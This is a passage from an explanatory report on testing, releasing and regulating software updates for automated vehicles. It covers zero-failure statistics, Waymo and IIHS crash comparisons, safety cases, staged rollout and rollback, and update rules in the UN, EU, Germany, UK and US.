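De Freitas and colleagues (2021) wanted to replace dilemmas with what they called commonsense tests. Society presumes that a person who passes a driving test has enough common sense to handle situations the test did not cover, but they argued that nobody should presume this of software. A commonsense test might place a fallen branch in the lane. The car should cross the centre line to get round it if the road ahead is clear, and wait if a bend hides oncoming traffic. Most drivers would agree on both answers. Their agreement would still only show what people think, so LaCroix's objection would apply if anyone called the result an ethics score. As a test of competent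 driving, it is much more useful than a dilemma, because cars meet obstructions every day and engineers can check whether the preferred answer leads to fewer injuries.

In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) similarly find that most simulation tests focus on avoiding collisions and neglect the overall quality of the driving. A car can pass such tests by braking quickly even if it habitually drives too fast past parked vans.

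Dilemma scenes remain useful for finding out what a car does when no safe trajectory exists. A safety layer may reject every option, and engineers need to know whether the car then brakes, keeps its last plan or does something nobody intended. They can also start the same scene five seconds earlier to see whether the car slows down in time to avoid the dilemma.

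## How much evidence a new version needs

A version that passes every test may still fail in situations its testers never tried. Before releasing it, a company needs to know how high the version's failure rate could be. Simple statistics set an upper limit on that rate, but unavoidable crashes are so rare that the limit stays far too high to be reassuring.

### What zero failures can establish

Suppose that a version fails in a fraction p of emergencies. The probability that it gets through n independent emergencies without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

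(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a new version has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

If a version handles 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A version that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. If a company keeps submitting versions of this quality, one will more likely than not pass by the 14th attempt. Anyone judging a version that passed therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

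Simulated trials are seldom independent. If engineers make 3,000 trials by varying each of 30 basic scenes in 100 small ways, most variations of a scene may pass or fail together. The engineers would then learn little more than they would from 30 trials, which give a limit of about 10%. All the trials also share one simulator, so an error such as too much tyre grip may turn failures into passes in every braking scene.

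The limit also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose 1% of real emergencies involve someone lying on the road, as in the Cruise crash, and the test set contains none. A version that fails in every such case can pass all 3,000 trials and still fail in at least 1% of real emergencies, ten times the calculated limit.

Simulating ordinary traffic instead of predefined scenes reduces this second problem. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that does this and can estimate crashes per mile. In about 6,000 runs, the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The planner was given perfect information about its surroundings, so the result reflects planning alone. A good planner would crash far less often, so estimating its crash rate would take vastly more simulated driving,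 and the estimate would still depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

### How many miles rare crashes require

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road miles. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

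That is the most favourable case, because it assumes a perfect record. If a fleet's true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For reported injuries, which are much more common, 161 million miles would be enough.

Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, up from 220.6 million in March, or about 3.9 million miles a week. At that pace the fleet drives 275 million miles in 16 months, but its software changes repeatedly in that time. A version that stays in service for six weeks covers about 23 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, they show only that the version's fatality rate is below about 13 per 100 million miles, which is twelve times the human rate.

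Evidence about unavoidable crashes is even harder to gather. If a true dilemma occurs once every 50 million miles, as assumed earlier, Waymo's whole record contains about five. To show that a version chooses badly in fewer than 10% of dilemmas, engineers would need to see it choose well in 30 dilemmas in a row. That would take 1.5 billion miles, or more than seven years at Waymo's pace, with no revisions in that time. Most of the evidence on crash behaviour therefore has to come from simulation and track tests.

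### What fleet records show about overall safety

Waymo publishes the largest record. It compares crashes on surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles on similar streets in the same areas. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and corrects the figure for injury crashes because people do not report about 32% of them to the police. These are the results to June 2026:

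| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |
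| Front-to-rear crash with injury | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from applying a standard formula for rare events to the rounded counts. They leave out any uncertainty in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is greater. Waymo also had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag fired, while human drivers would have had 54. By the rule for zero failures, Waymo's true rate of such crashes is probably at least 94% lower than the human rate.

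The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read 736 crash reports from all operators and kept the 22% they thought a person would normally have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, the 95% interval around the 68% reduction is about 60% to 76%.

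Results vary widely by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* lists crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, though it counts injury crashes and covers a longer period. That figure depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), but the company's human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If the benchmark adjusts too much for dense streets, it overstates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

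Critics also object to the comparison group. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for all drivers. They were still 86% and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, so newer equipment alone explains little of the gap. The study did not separate out sober, attentive drivers, who would be harder to beat.

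Empty cars are another complication, since nobody inside them can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering every American operator, finds that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, 44% did, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That 42% applies to how often a crash causes an injury, not to how often cars crash. Waymo points out that its airbags fire even in an empty car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think that empty cars explain only a small part of its lower crash rate.

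Jang also finds that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind (95% interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The ratio would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they cause rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this. About four-fifths of the driverless crashes in the preprint's comparison period involved Waymo's cars.

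There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on these streets than the human drivers around them. We can infer little from it about other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) also calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system.

### What fleet records leave open about unavoidable crashes

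A company could have an excellent safety record despite a terrible crash policy, because a low crash rate mostly reflects how seldom its cars get into dangerous situations. Suppose a second fleet has Waymo's record, except that it also makes the worse choice in five dilemmas and seriously injures someone each time. It would have 8 serious crashes instead of 3, still 86% fewer than human drivers. Its injury crashes would rise from 183 to 188, well within the variation expected from chance alone.

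A count of injuries also doesn't show what else the car could have done. When a car hits a pedestrian at 10 km/h, this may be the best possible result of an emergency, or the car may have been able to steer into an empty lane. Investigators can tell which only by reconstructing each event. In the Infobae article, Koopman gives a related warning that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases.

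### How a lower total can hide harm to cyclists

Suppose a revision makes a car keep further from oncoming traffic, which moves it closer to cyclists. These invented figures show people injured per 100 million miles:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 18 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 73 |

Total injuries fall by 19%, while cyclists' injuries rise by half. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection, it would take about 156 million miles to confirm the fall in total injuries and about 370 million to confirm the rise for cyclists. At 3.9 million miles a week, the company could announce the improvement a year before it had firm evidence of the harm.

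Waymo's record shows large reductions for both pedestrians and cyclists compared with human drivers, so its cars do not appear to have shifted harm onto either group as a whole. Seven pedestrian crashes are too few to show whether harm has shifted onto a smaller group, such as children or wheelchair users.

### Whether old miles count for a new version

Waymo's figures combine every software version since the service began. The company argues that dividing the miles by version would leave too little data for firm conclusions, and that researchers pool data in the same way for other safety features. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect to date, but much less useful for judging a newly installed version.

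A recent deterioration could easily go unnoticed in the total. Waymo's fleet averages about 1.3 pedestrian crashes with injury per quarter. If a revision doubled the risk, the expected number would be 2.6. But even with no change in risk, about one quarter in seven would have three or more, so three crashes in a quarter would not show that the revision was at fault.

Old miles can still support a new version if engineers know where the two versions behave differently. Let R₁ be the old version's rate of injury crashes, d the number of times per million miles that the new version would do something different, and h the probability that it then injures someone. The new version's rate, R₂, satisfies

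R₂ ≤ R₁ + d × h

because wherever the versions act identically, the old record still applies. With R₁ = 0.67 per million miles, d = 10 and h = 1%, the new rate is at most 0.77. To show that h is below 1%, engineers need 300 independent, representative cases of different behaviour without an injury. Waymo's fleet would produce that many in about eight weeks, and engineers could examine them in simulation before letting the new version drive.

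This works best for small, local revisions. A retrained planner differs slightly from the old one almost everywhere, so someone must decide how large a difference has to be to count. An overall similarity score is not enough, because emergencies make up much less than 0.1% of driving, and two planners may agree in 99.9% of recorded moments yet disagree in every emergency.

### Impact analysis

An impact analysis works out which old evidence a revision has made unreliable. Engineers start with the part they changed, trace every other part that uses its output, and list the situations in which any of them could now act differently. Two revisions to the same car can have very different results:

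| Evidence for the old version | New 15 mph limit beside school queues | Retrained planner |
|---|---|---|
| Brake tests on a track | Still valid | Still valid |
| Pedestrian detection tests | Still valid | Still valid if the perception software is unchanged |
| Simulated scenes away from schools | Valid once engineers confirm that the limit never applies there | Run again |
| Fleet crash rate | Still useful away from schools | A baseline for comparison, not evidence of safety |

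The tracing matters because an unchanged part can fail when its input changes, as happened in Waymo's school-bus case. Engineers who checked only the changed code could have missed that fault.

### Safety cases under UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what such an argument should cover. It does not set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The company must state its claims, support each with evidence, have an independent assessor examine the argument, and update it when the product changes.

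If a revision lets a car swerve more readily, engineers might claim that cyclists are at no greater risk than before. They could support this with simulated swerves beside cyclists, track tests of the steering, and records of how well the sensors detect bicycles. Each item of evidence should be labeled with the software version it applies to. Engineers then use the impact analysis to identify which items to repeat. If they cannot replace an invalid item, they have to narrow the claim, for instance by allowing the new swerve only in daylight.

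A company that writes its own safety case can choose favourable evidence, so an assessor should look for results that would refute a claim and ask what happened to tests the argument leaves out. Waymo says it checks each candidate version against acceptance criteria before release, and that its good fleet results alone do not show that the system is safe enough. Waymo is right not to treat those results as sufficient, but its public explanation does not give the criteria's values, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

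### Running the new version without control of the car

Before release, a company can run the new version inside cars that the old version is driving, a method called shadow mode. The new version receives the same sensor data and plans its own trajectory, but only the old version's commands reach the brakes and steering. Engineers can then count how often the two plans differ, find situations missing from the simulator and check that the new version runs fast enough on the car's computer.

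Shadow mode becomes less informative after the first disagreement. Suppose the new version would have slowed down beside a row of parked vans, but the old version, which is driving, keeps going. When a child steps out three seconds later, the new version has to plan from a speed it would not have been driving at. Its response shows how it handles an emergency that it might have prevented. To learn what would have happened, engineers have to simulate the scene from the point where the versions first differed, including how other people would have reacted.

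### Releasing in stages

A company can limit the damage from an undetected fault by giving the new version to a few cars first. With a fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week, a staged release might look like this:

| Stage | Total miles on the new version | Injury-crash rate that zero injuries would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of cars for one week | 39,000 | More than 1 in 13,000 miles |
| Then 10% for two weeks | 819,000 | More than 1 in 273,000 miles |
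| Then 50% for two weeks | 4.7 million | More than 1 in 1.6 million miles |

Waymo's current rate is about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. It would therefore take five weeks, until the end of the third stage, for a record without injury crashes to show that the new version is no worse. Even an equally safe version would have only about a 4% chance of getting that far without one. The early stages can reveal a major defect, but they provide almost no evidence about rare crashes.

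The comparison is fairer if the company assigns the two versions to cars at random within each city. Weather, traffic and road works then affect both groups alike. If the company instead starts the new version on quiet streets, which is safer for the public, it learns little about how that version will handle busy ones.

### Warning indicators and stopping rules

Because injuries are rare, engineers monitor more frequent signs of trouble, such as near misses, traffic violations and calls for remote help. UL 4600 uses the term safety performance indicators for measurements used to check whether claims in the safety case still hold. If one claim is that a car almost never passes a stopped school bus, a rise in violations undermines that claim even if no child is hurt.

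A stopping rule sets in advance what result will halt the release. Suppose the old version has about 20 near misses in a million miles, as in the earlier example. The company could stop the release if the new version has 30 or more in its first million. If the new version's true rate is the same as the old one's, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. If the rate has doubled, the chance of stopping is about 96%, but if it has risen by a fifth, the chance is only 13%. Checking the results every day leads to more false alarms, so daily checks need stricter limits.

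Engineers should stop a release after a single case of some events, such as a car starting to move with a person underneath it, rather than wait for a statistically significant number.

Indicators also have to cover the fleet as a whole. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) warns that one faulty update or a large power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once, because they all run the same software. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how, during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars asked for remote help at dark traffic signals faster than staff could answer, and several stopped together at the same junctions. Waymo reported no crashes or injuries, so a crash count would have missed the problem, but the length of the queue for remote help would have shown it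 immediately.

### Rollback

Rollback, or reinstalling the previous version, limits harm only if the company notices the fault and acts quickly. A defect that adds one injury crash per million miles would cause about four extra injury crashes a week across Waymo's whole fleet, compared with 0.04 if only 1% of the cars had it. In the school-bus case, eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the end of the repair.

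The old version also has to remain usable. If the company has since changed the maps, sensors or data format, the old software may no longer work properly. Engineers should therefore keep a compatible copy and practise reinstalling it. They also need to remember why they replaced the old version, because if it had a dangerous fault, taking cars off certain roads may be safer than putting it back.

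### What counts as safe enough

The most common standard is that an automated car should be safer than the average human driver. Germany's ethics commission adopted a version that engineers call a positive risk balance. The standard's main attraction is that replacing the average driver with such a car reduces total harm. Opinions differ on how large the margin should be. Koopman and Widen cite a RAND report that supported release at a 10% improvement. They also cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe.

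Koopman and Widen accept the comparison as a minimum but think it can hide serious faults. In one example, automatic emergency braking makes a car much safer, while the self-driving software makes it somewhat more dangerous. The car is still safer than an average fleet of older vehicles, but it would be even safer with a human driver and the braking system. In another example, total deaths fall by half, but everyone who is killed or injured is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept that result, especially if the company could fix the fault at reasonable cost.

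Such cases support a second requirement, that no group of road users should become worse off. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall but may still be unacceptable, because pedestrians bear a new risk for other people's benefit. Applied strictly, the requirement would block almost any revision, because someone can always define a group small enough to have become worse off. A workable requirement would specify the groups beforehand and limit how much worse off each could become.

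The requirement also needs a baseline, and for an update the previous version is a better one than human driving, because the company can simply keep using it. Waymo's cars had 9 cyclist crashes with injury where human drivers would have had 65. If an update doubled that number to 18, the cars would still have 72% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Human driving is a sensible baseline for deciding whether a service may operate at all.

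Opponents of long testing argue that delay leads to more deaths. Slotkin notes that about 115 people die on American roads on an average day. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out both sides: cars released early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Koopman and Widen object on ethical grounds that early release puts today's road users at risk for the sake of future ones, who may never benefit.

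Delaying an update usually does much less harm than delaying a first release, because the company's cars keep running version 1 in the meantime instead of leaving those miles to human drivers. Suppose version 2 would lower injury crashes from 0.67 to 0.60 per million miles. At 3.9 million miles a week, a two-week delay would lead to about 0.55 more injury crashes. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that version 2 contains a defect that raises the rate to 2.0, and that the company would take two weeks to notice it and reinstall version 1. The expected number of extra injury crashes from the defect if version 2 is released immediately is then about 0.52. Two weeks of extra testing would therefore prevent roughly as many crashes as it caused if it were certain to find the defect, and would do more harm than good if it usually missed the defect.

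Halving the chance of a defect makes immediate release the better choice, while a defect that would take two months to notice makes testing much more valuable. If a known fault in version 1 is already hurting people, each week of delay for testing does more harm, unless the company can keep its cars away from the situations in which the fault occurs.

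## How regulators control software changes today

A company satisfied with its own evidence may still need permission to install a new software version, depending on where its cars drive. American federal law generally lets the company install it without telling anyone, while China requires approval. In the European Union, whether the company needs permission depends partly on how it described the car when it first applied for approval.

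An invented revision shows the differences. A robotaxi company uses a planner like the one in the brake-or-swerve example, and its engineers cut the weight on worst harm from 0.20 to 0.18. The car now swerves in some emergencies where it used to brake in its lane. In the engineers' tests, total injuries fall slightly, but cyclists in the next lane face more risk. The engineers have found no fault in the old version but consider the new one better.

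### UN Regulation 156 on software updates

Under type approval, an authority examines a car's design, and the manufacturer then builds copies of it. Lawmakers designed this process for cars that stay the same after sale. A software update can change overnight how all those copies drive, so UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers the manufacturer's procedures as well as the vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to assess, record and install updates. These updates include those that a workshop installs by cable, according to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software vendor itemis.

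For each update, the manufacturer itself must decide whether the change affects an existing approval. It must also record the update's purpose, the systems it touches and the checks it passed. If the change affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before release. Otherwise it can install the update without asking. The authority mainly checks that the manufacturer has a sound procedure for deciding which updates affect an approval.

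The new weight should count as a change that affects the approval, because it alters what the car does in an emergency. But a lot depends on the wording of the approval documents. If they state that the car swerves only into an empty lane, the new version contradicts them. If they state only that the car brakes or steers to minimise risk, they describe both versions, and the manufacturer could argue that nothing relevant has changed. A vague description leaves the manufacturer more freedom to alter the car later. Retrained networks are harder to judge, because the engineers may not know that emergency behaviour has changed.

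Approved software also has an identification number, the RXSWIN. This number changes only when an update leads to a new or extended approval, so an update the manufacturer considers minor keeps the old number. Regulators may soon hear about such updates less often. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a working paper that proposes dropping a duty to declare every change of software version, on the grounds that manufacturers already declare versions under each relevant regulation.

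### Approval of driverless cars in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles that drive in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and for those that park themselves. The manufacturer gives the approval authority a file with its safety concept, acceptance criteria, test results and the uncertainty of those results. The file must also outline the software architecture, for example with a block diagram. The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, audits the manufacturer's safety management and makes spot checks to confirm that the actual design matches the file. It may also test any of the performance requirements itself.

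The EU's general law on vehicle approval, Regulation 2018/858, requires the manufacturer to tell the authority when information in this file changes. The authority then decides whether the change needs new tests or only new paperwork. If the robotaxi company reports the new weight, officials can therefore delay the change until they see evidence about swerving.

Two of the performance requirements are directly relevant to that evidence. One requires the car to avoid hitting someone who cuts in at a closing speed of 50 km/h if impact is more than 1.41 s away, or about 20 m. The other covers cases with less time, when the car may switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this makes the occupants and other road users safer. The new weight moves the point at which the car chooses between braking and swerving, so the company's existing evidence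 doesn't cover the change.

The other requirement is that when a pedestrian or cyclist emerges from behind an obstacle, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits them, whatever manoeuvre it is performing. A revision that favours swerving could fail this test, because a swerve leaves less grip for braking. A car that only brakes can also fail. The one in the first worked example slowed by only 18 km/h, from 50 to 32 km/h, when its brakes acted late. The regulation sets no minimum distance at which the requirement applies, although no car could meet it for someone who steps out 1 m ahead. It suggests using the test scenes of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, as guidance, so those scenes may determine how strict the requirement is in practice.

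Statistics from the road can't show whether the revision is safe enough. The regulation's indicative limit is one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule for zero failures, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets this limit. The EU allows only 1,500 registrations a year for most types of driverless vehicle, and 1,500 cars that each drive 12 hours a day would need about four and a half years to reach that total. The authority therefore has to judge the new weight mainly on simulations, track tests and the company's reasoning.

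The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift the limit of 1,500, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars must avoid every collision with anyone who crosses or cuts into their path, so for parking, at least, European law puts preventing crashes ahead of choosing between victims. The cars may drive at up to 30 km/h, and a car braking at 8 m/s² needs more than 4 m to stop from that speed. The manufacturer can therefore meet the collision rule only by making the car slow down wherever someone might be hidden.

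### What the authority learns after release

A driverless car approved in the EU must record the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre, any collision it detects, and any lane changes in the 30 seconds before these events. Each entry includes the time, the position, the reason where appropriate, and either the RXSWIN or the software version. If the log contains the version, an investigator could count how often cars swerved before and after the revision. If it contains only the RXSWIN, and the company treated the new weight as a minor change, entries from the two versions will have the same RXSWIN and the investigator won't be able to use the log to tell them apart.

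The regulation's list of recorded data also doesn't include the rejected trajectories or their scores, so the log would not show that braking scored almost as well. The authority would have to ask the company for its own records to find that out.

The regulation recommends enough storage for 2,500 time stamps, which is meant to cover six months of use. That works out to about 14 a day. Once the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest. A taxi that works all day in a busy city may record more than that and start losing entries in less than six months.

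The manufacturer must also report on how its cars perform in service. Under the regulation, in-service monitoring covers everything the manufacturer collects, while in-service reporting covers only what it sends to the authority as evidence of safety. Officials therefore normally see a selection that the company has prepared. The manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its lifetime, even after officials approve it.

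If the swerves prove dangerous, the authorities can require the manufacturer to correct or recall the cars, and the authority that granted the approval can withdraw it. Member states also keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in their own traffic, so a country could restrict the service even if another country had approved the car.

### Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority

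In Germany, the approval authority is the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). Its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* explains that the KBA can approve small series of driverless vehicles under the EU regulation, but first needs a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system. If the KBA approved the robotaxi, the company would report the new weight to it.

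Germany has its own rules for driverless cars in approved operating areas. The KBA grants the operating permit for the vehicle, while the authorities of the federal state approve the area. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the car's keeper to store data, including the software version, in situations such as accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves or lane changes. The KBA may demand these data to monitor safe operation. Parliament passed Section 1g in 2021, together with the section on unavoidable harm.

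These rules suit the invented revision unusually well. If a company makes its cars swerve more often, the keeper will have to record more events, even if nobody is hurt. The KBA could therefore notice a problem with cyclists long before it appeared in crash figures. It would still have to ask for the data and compare software versions, and requiring the data to be stored, as the Act does, doesn't guarantee that anyone will do this after each update.

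### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. The global technical regulation also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States and China, but these countries must turn it into national law before it binds any company.

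As of late 2026, neither text controls software updates. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on July 30. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. Even then, the EU will have to incorporate it into its own law. According to the European Commission (2025), UN regulations become part of EU type approval either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules.

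The new rules rely less on fixed tests than older vehicle regulations do. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation. Authorities would assess whether the manufacturer's tests and simulations were suitable, and could require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

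This approach could catch a revision that passes every standard test. Suppose none of the fixed scenes contains both a pedestrian ahead and a cyclist in the next lane. Cutting the weight would then change no test result. But a safety case should include a claim about swerving near cyclists, and an official could ask the company to demonstrate a swerve with a cyclist present. This only works if the official thinks to ask. A fixed test is cruder, but a company can't pass it by persuading an official.

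The draft also requires on-board data storage and reports of "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. These reports are meant to let regulators learn from cars already on the road, but regulators would learn about a swerve that narrowly missed a cyclist only if it counted as significant.

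Most powers over a car's approval belong to the authority that granted it. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph in Regulation 185 on approval authorities' powers also covered authorities in countries that receive a car approved elsewhere, and the United Kingdom's representative answered that it covered only the authority granting the approval. If a city's cars were approved abroad, its own national authority might therefore have fewer rights to question the new weight than the foreign authority that approved them. The national authority can still refuse to let the cars operate. *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (electrive, 2026) stresses that the new regulation does not automatically allow driverless cars onto public roads, and that countries issue their own approvals within the common framework.

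Governments also disagree about how far to trust each other's audits. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of one discussion, several delegations opposed automatic recognition of certificates for management systems, including those for software updates, while industry representatives described situations where recognition would help. The new rules are already being revised. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

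### The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for self-driving cars in Great Britain. The transport secretary must decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, which the Act defines as meeting "an acceptably safe standard" with an acceptably low risk of traffic offences. When judging safety, the secretary must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

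In June 2026 the government published a draft of this statement for consultation, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on September 9. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) lists cyber resilience and explainability among the principles, and adds that the statement will also inform how the government assesses the fleet's performance over time.

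The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. Part 5, which covers permits for automated passenger services, took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). Restrictions on marketing a car as self-driving follow on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Authorisation still depends on the safety principles. Under a 2018 law, the transport secretary could list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list was still empty.

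A robotaxi company operating in Britain in late 2026 would therefore have to report the new weight only if the conditions in its passenger permit required it. Officials could also use the permit to act against the service. Once authorisation begins, the authorised company will have to ensure that the car still meets the legal test after every update, and the secretary will be able to change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if it doesn't.

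The principle of explainability might make the revision easier to assess, depending on the final text. A company with a written cost function could say which weight it had changed and show the scores for braking and swerving. A company that had retrained a neural network might only be able to describe how the car behaved in tests. If officials accept that description as an explanation, the principle will add little to ordinary testing. If they insist on reasons for individual manoeuvres, the principle could favour designs that engineers can inspect.

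### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own new cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA does not approve the designs before sale. None of those standards yet regulates how an automated driving system drives. The robotaxi company can install the new weight on its whole fleet without federal approval, and usually without telling NHTSA.

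This changes if the company decides that the old version had a safety defect. It must then file a recall report within five working days and remedy the cars, even if they have already received the software update that fixes the defect, as in Waymo's school-bus recall. The duty depends on why the company makes the change, not on how much it alters the car's behaviour. If two companies cut the same weight by the same amount, only the one that called its old version defective would have to report it. NHTSA can dispute a company's view, investigate, and order a recall if it finds a defect.

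NHTSA learns about problems mainly through crash reports. Its standing order requires companies to report specified crashes by set deadlines. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reported crashes involving automated driving systems from June to December 2025, and 787 involving driver assistance that a human must supervise. From June 2025 to July 2026, the agency's contacts with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Officials want to make the order a permanent regulation.

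NHTSA would receive a report if the revised car hit a cyclist, but not if it missed her by 20 cm. To learn of the near miss, the agency would depend on the press, the police or the company's goodwill, as it did for crashes before the order existed. It learned of the school-bus violations from the press. Federal regulators can therefore easily overlook a revision that produces many near misses and few collisions.

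### Federal changes under way

NHTSA has more control over cars that need an exemption from the existing safety standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. Since June 2025 the agency has been able to attach operating terms to an exemption and adjust them as the software develops or safety problems arise. In principle, it could use these terms to restrict a fleet whose cars had begun to swerve too readily. A robotaxi with ordinary controls needs no exemption, so the agency has no such terms to adjust, even if the software is identical.

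This form of control may shrink. NHTSA has proposed that cars without manual controls should no longer need windscreen wipers, defrosters or a display of the selected gear, and it is also revising the brake standard. These changes are sensible, since nobody looks through the windscreen to drive these cars. But as more designs without a steering wheel meet the standards, fewer will need an exemption, and the agency will have fewer operating terms to adjust.

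In March 2026, NHTSA began work on a new performance standard that could fill the gap. By law, such a standard must be practicable and objective, with tests that manufacturers can use to check whether their vehicles comply. A maximum impact speed in a defined scenario would qualify. A requirement to distribute risk fairly would not, unless someone first expressed it in numbers. NHTSA also voted for the UN's global regulation but has not yet made it US law.

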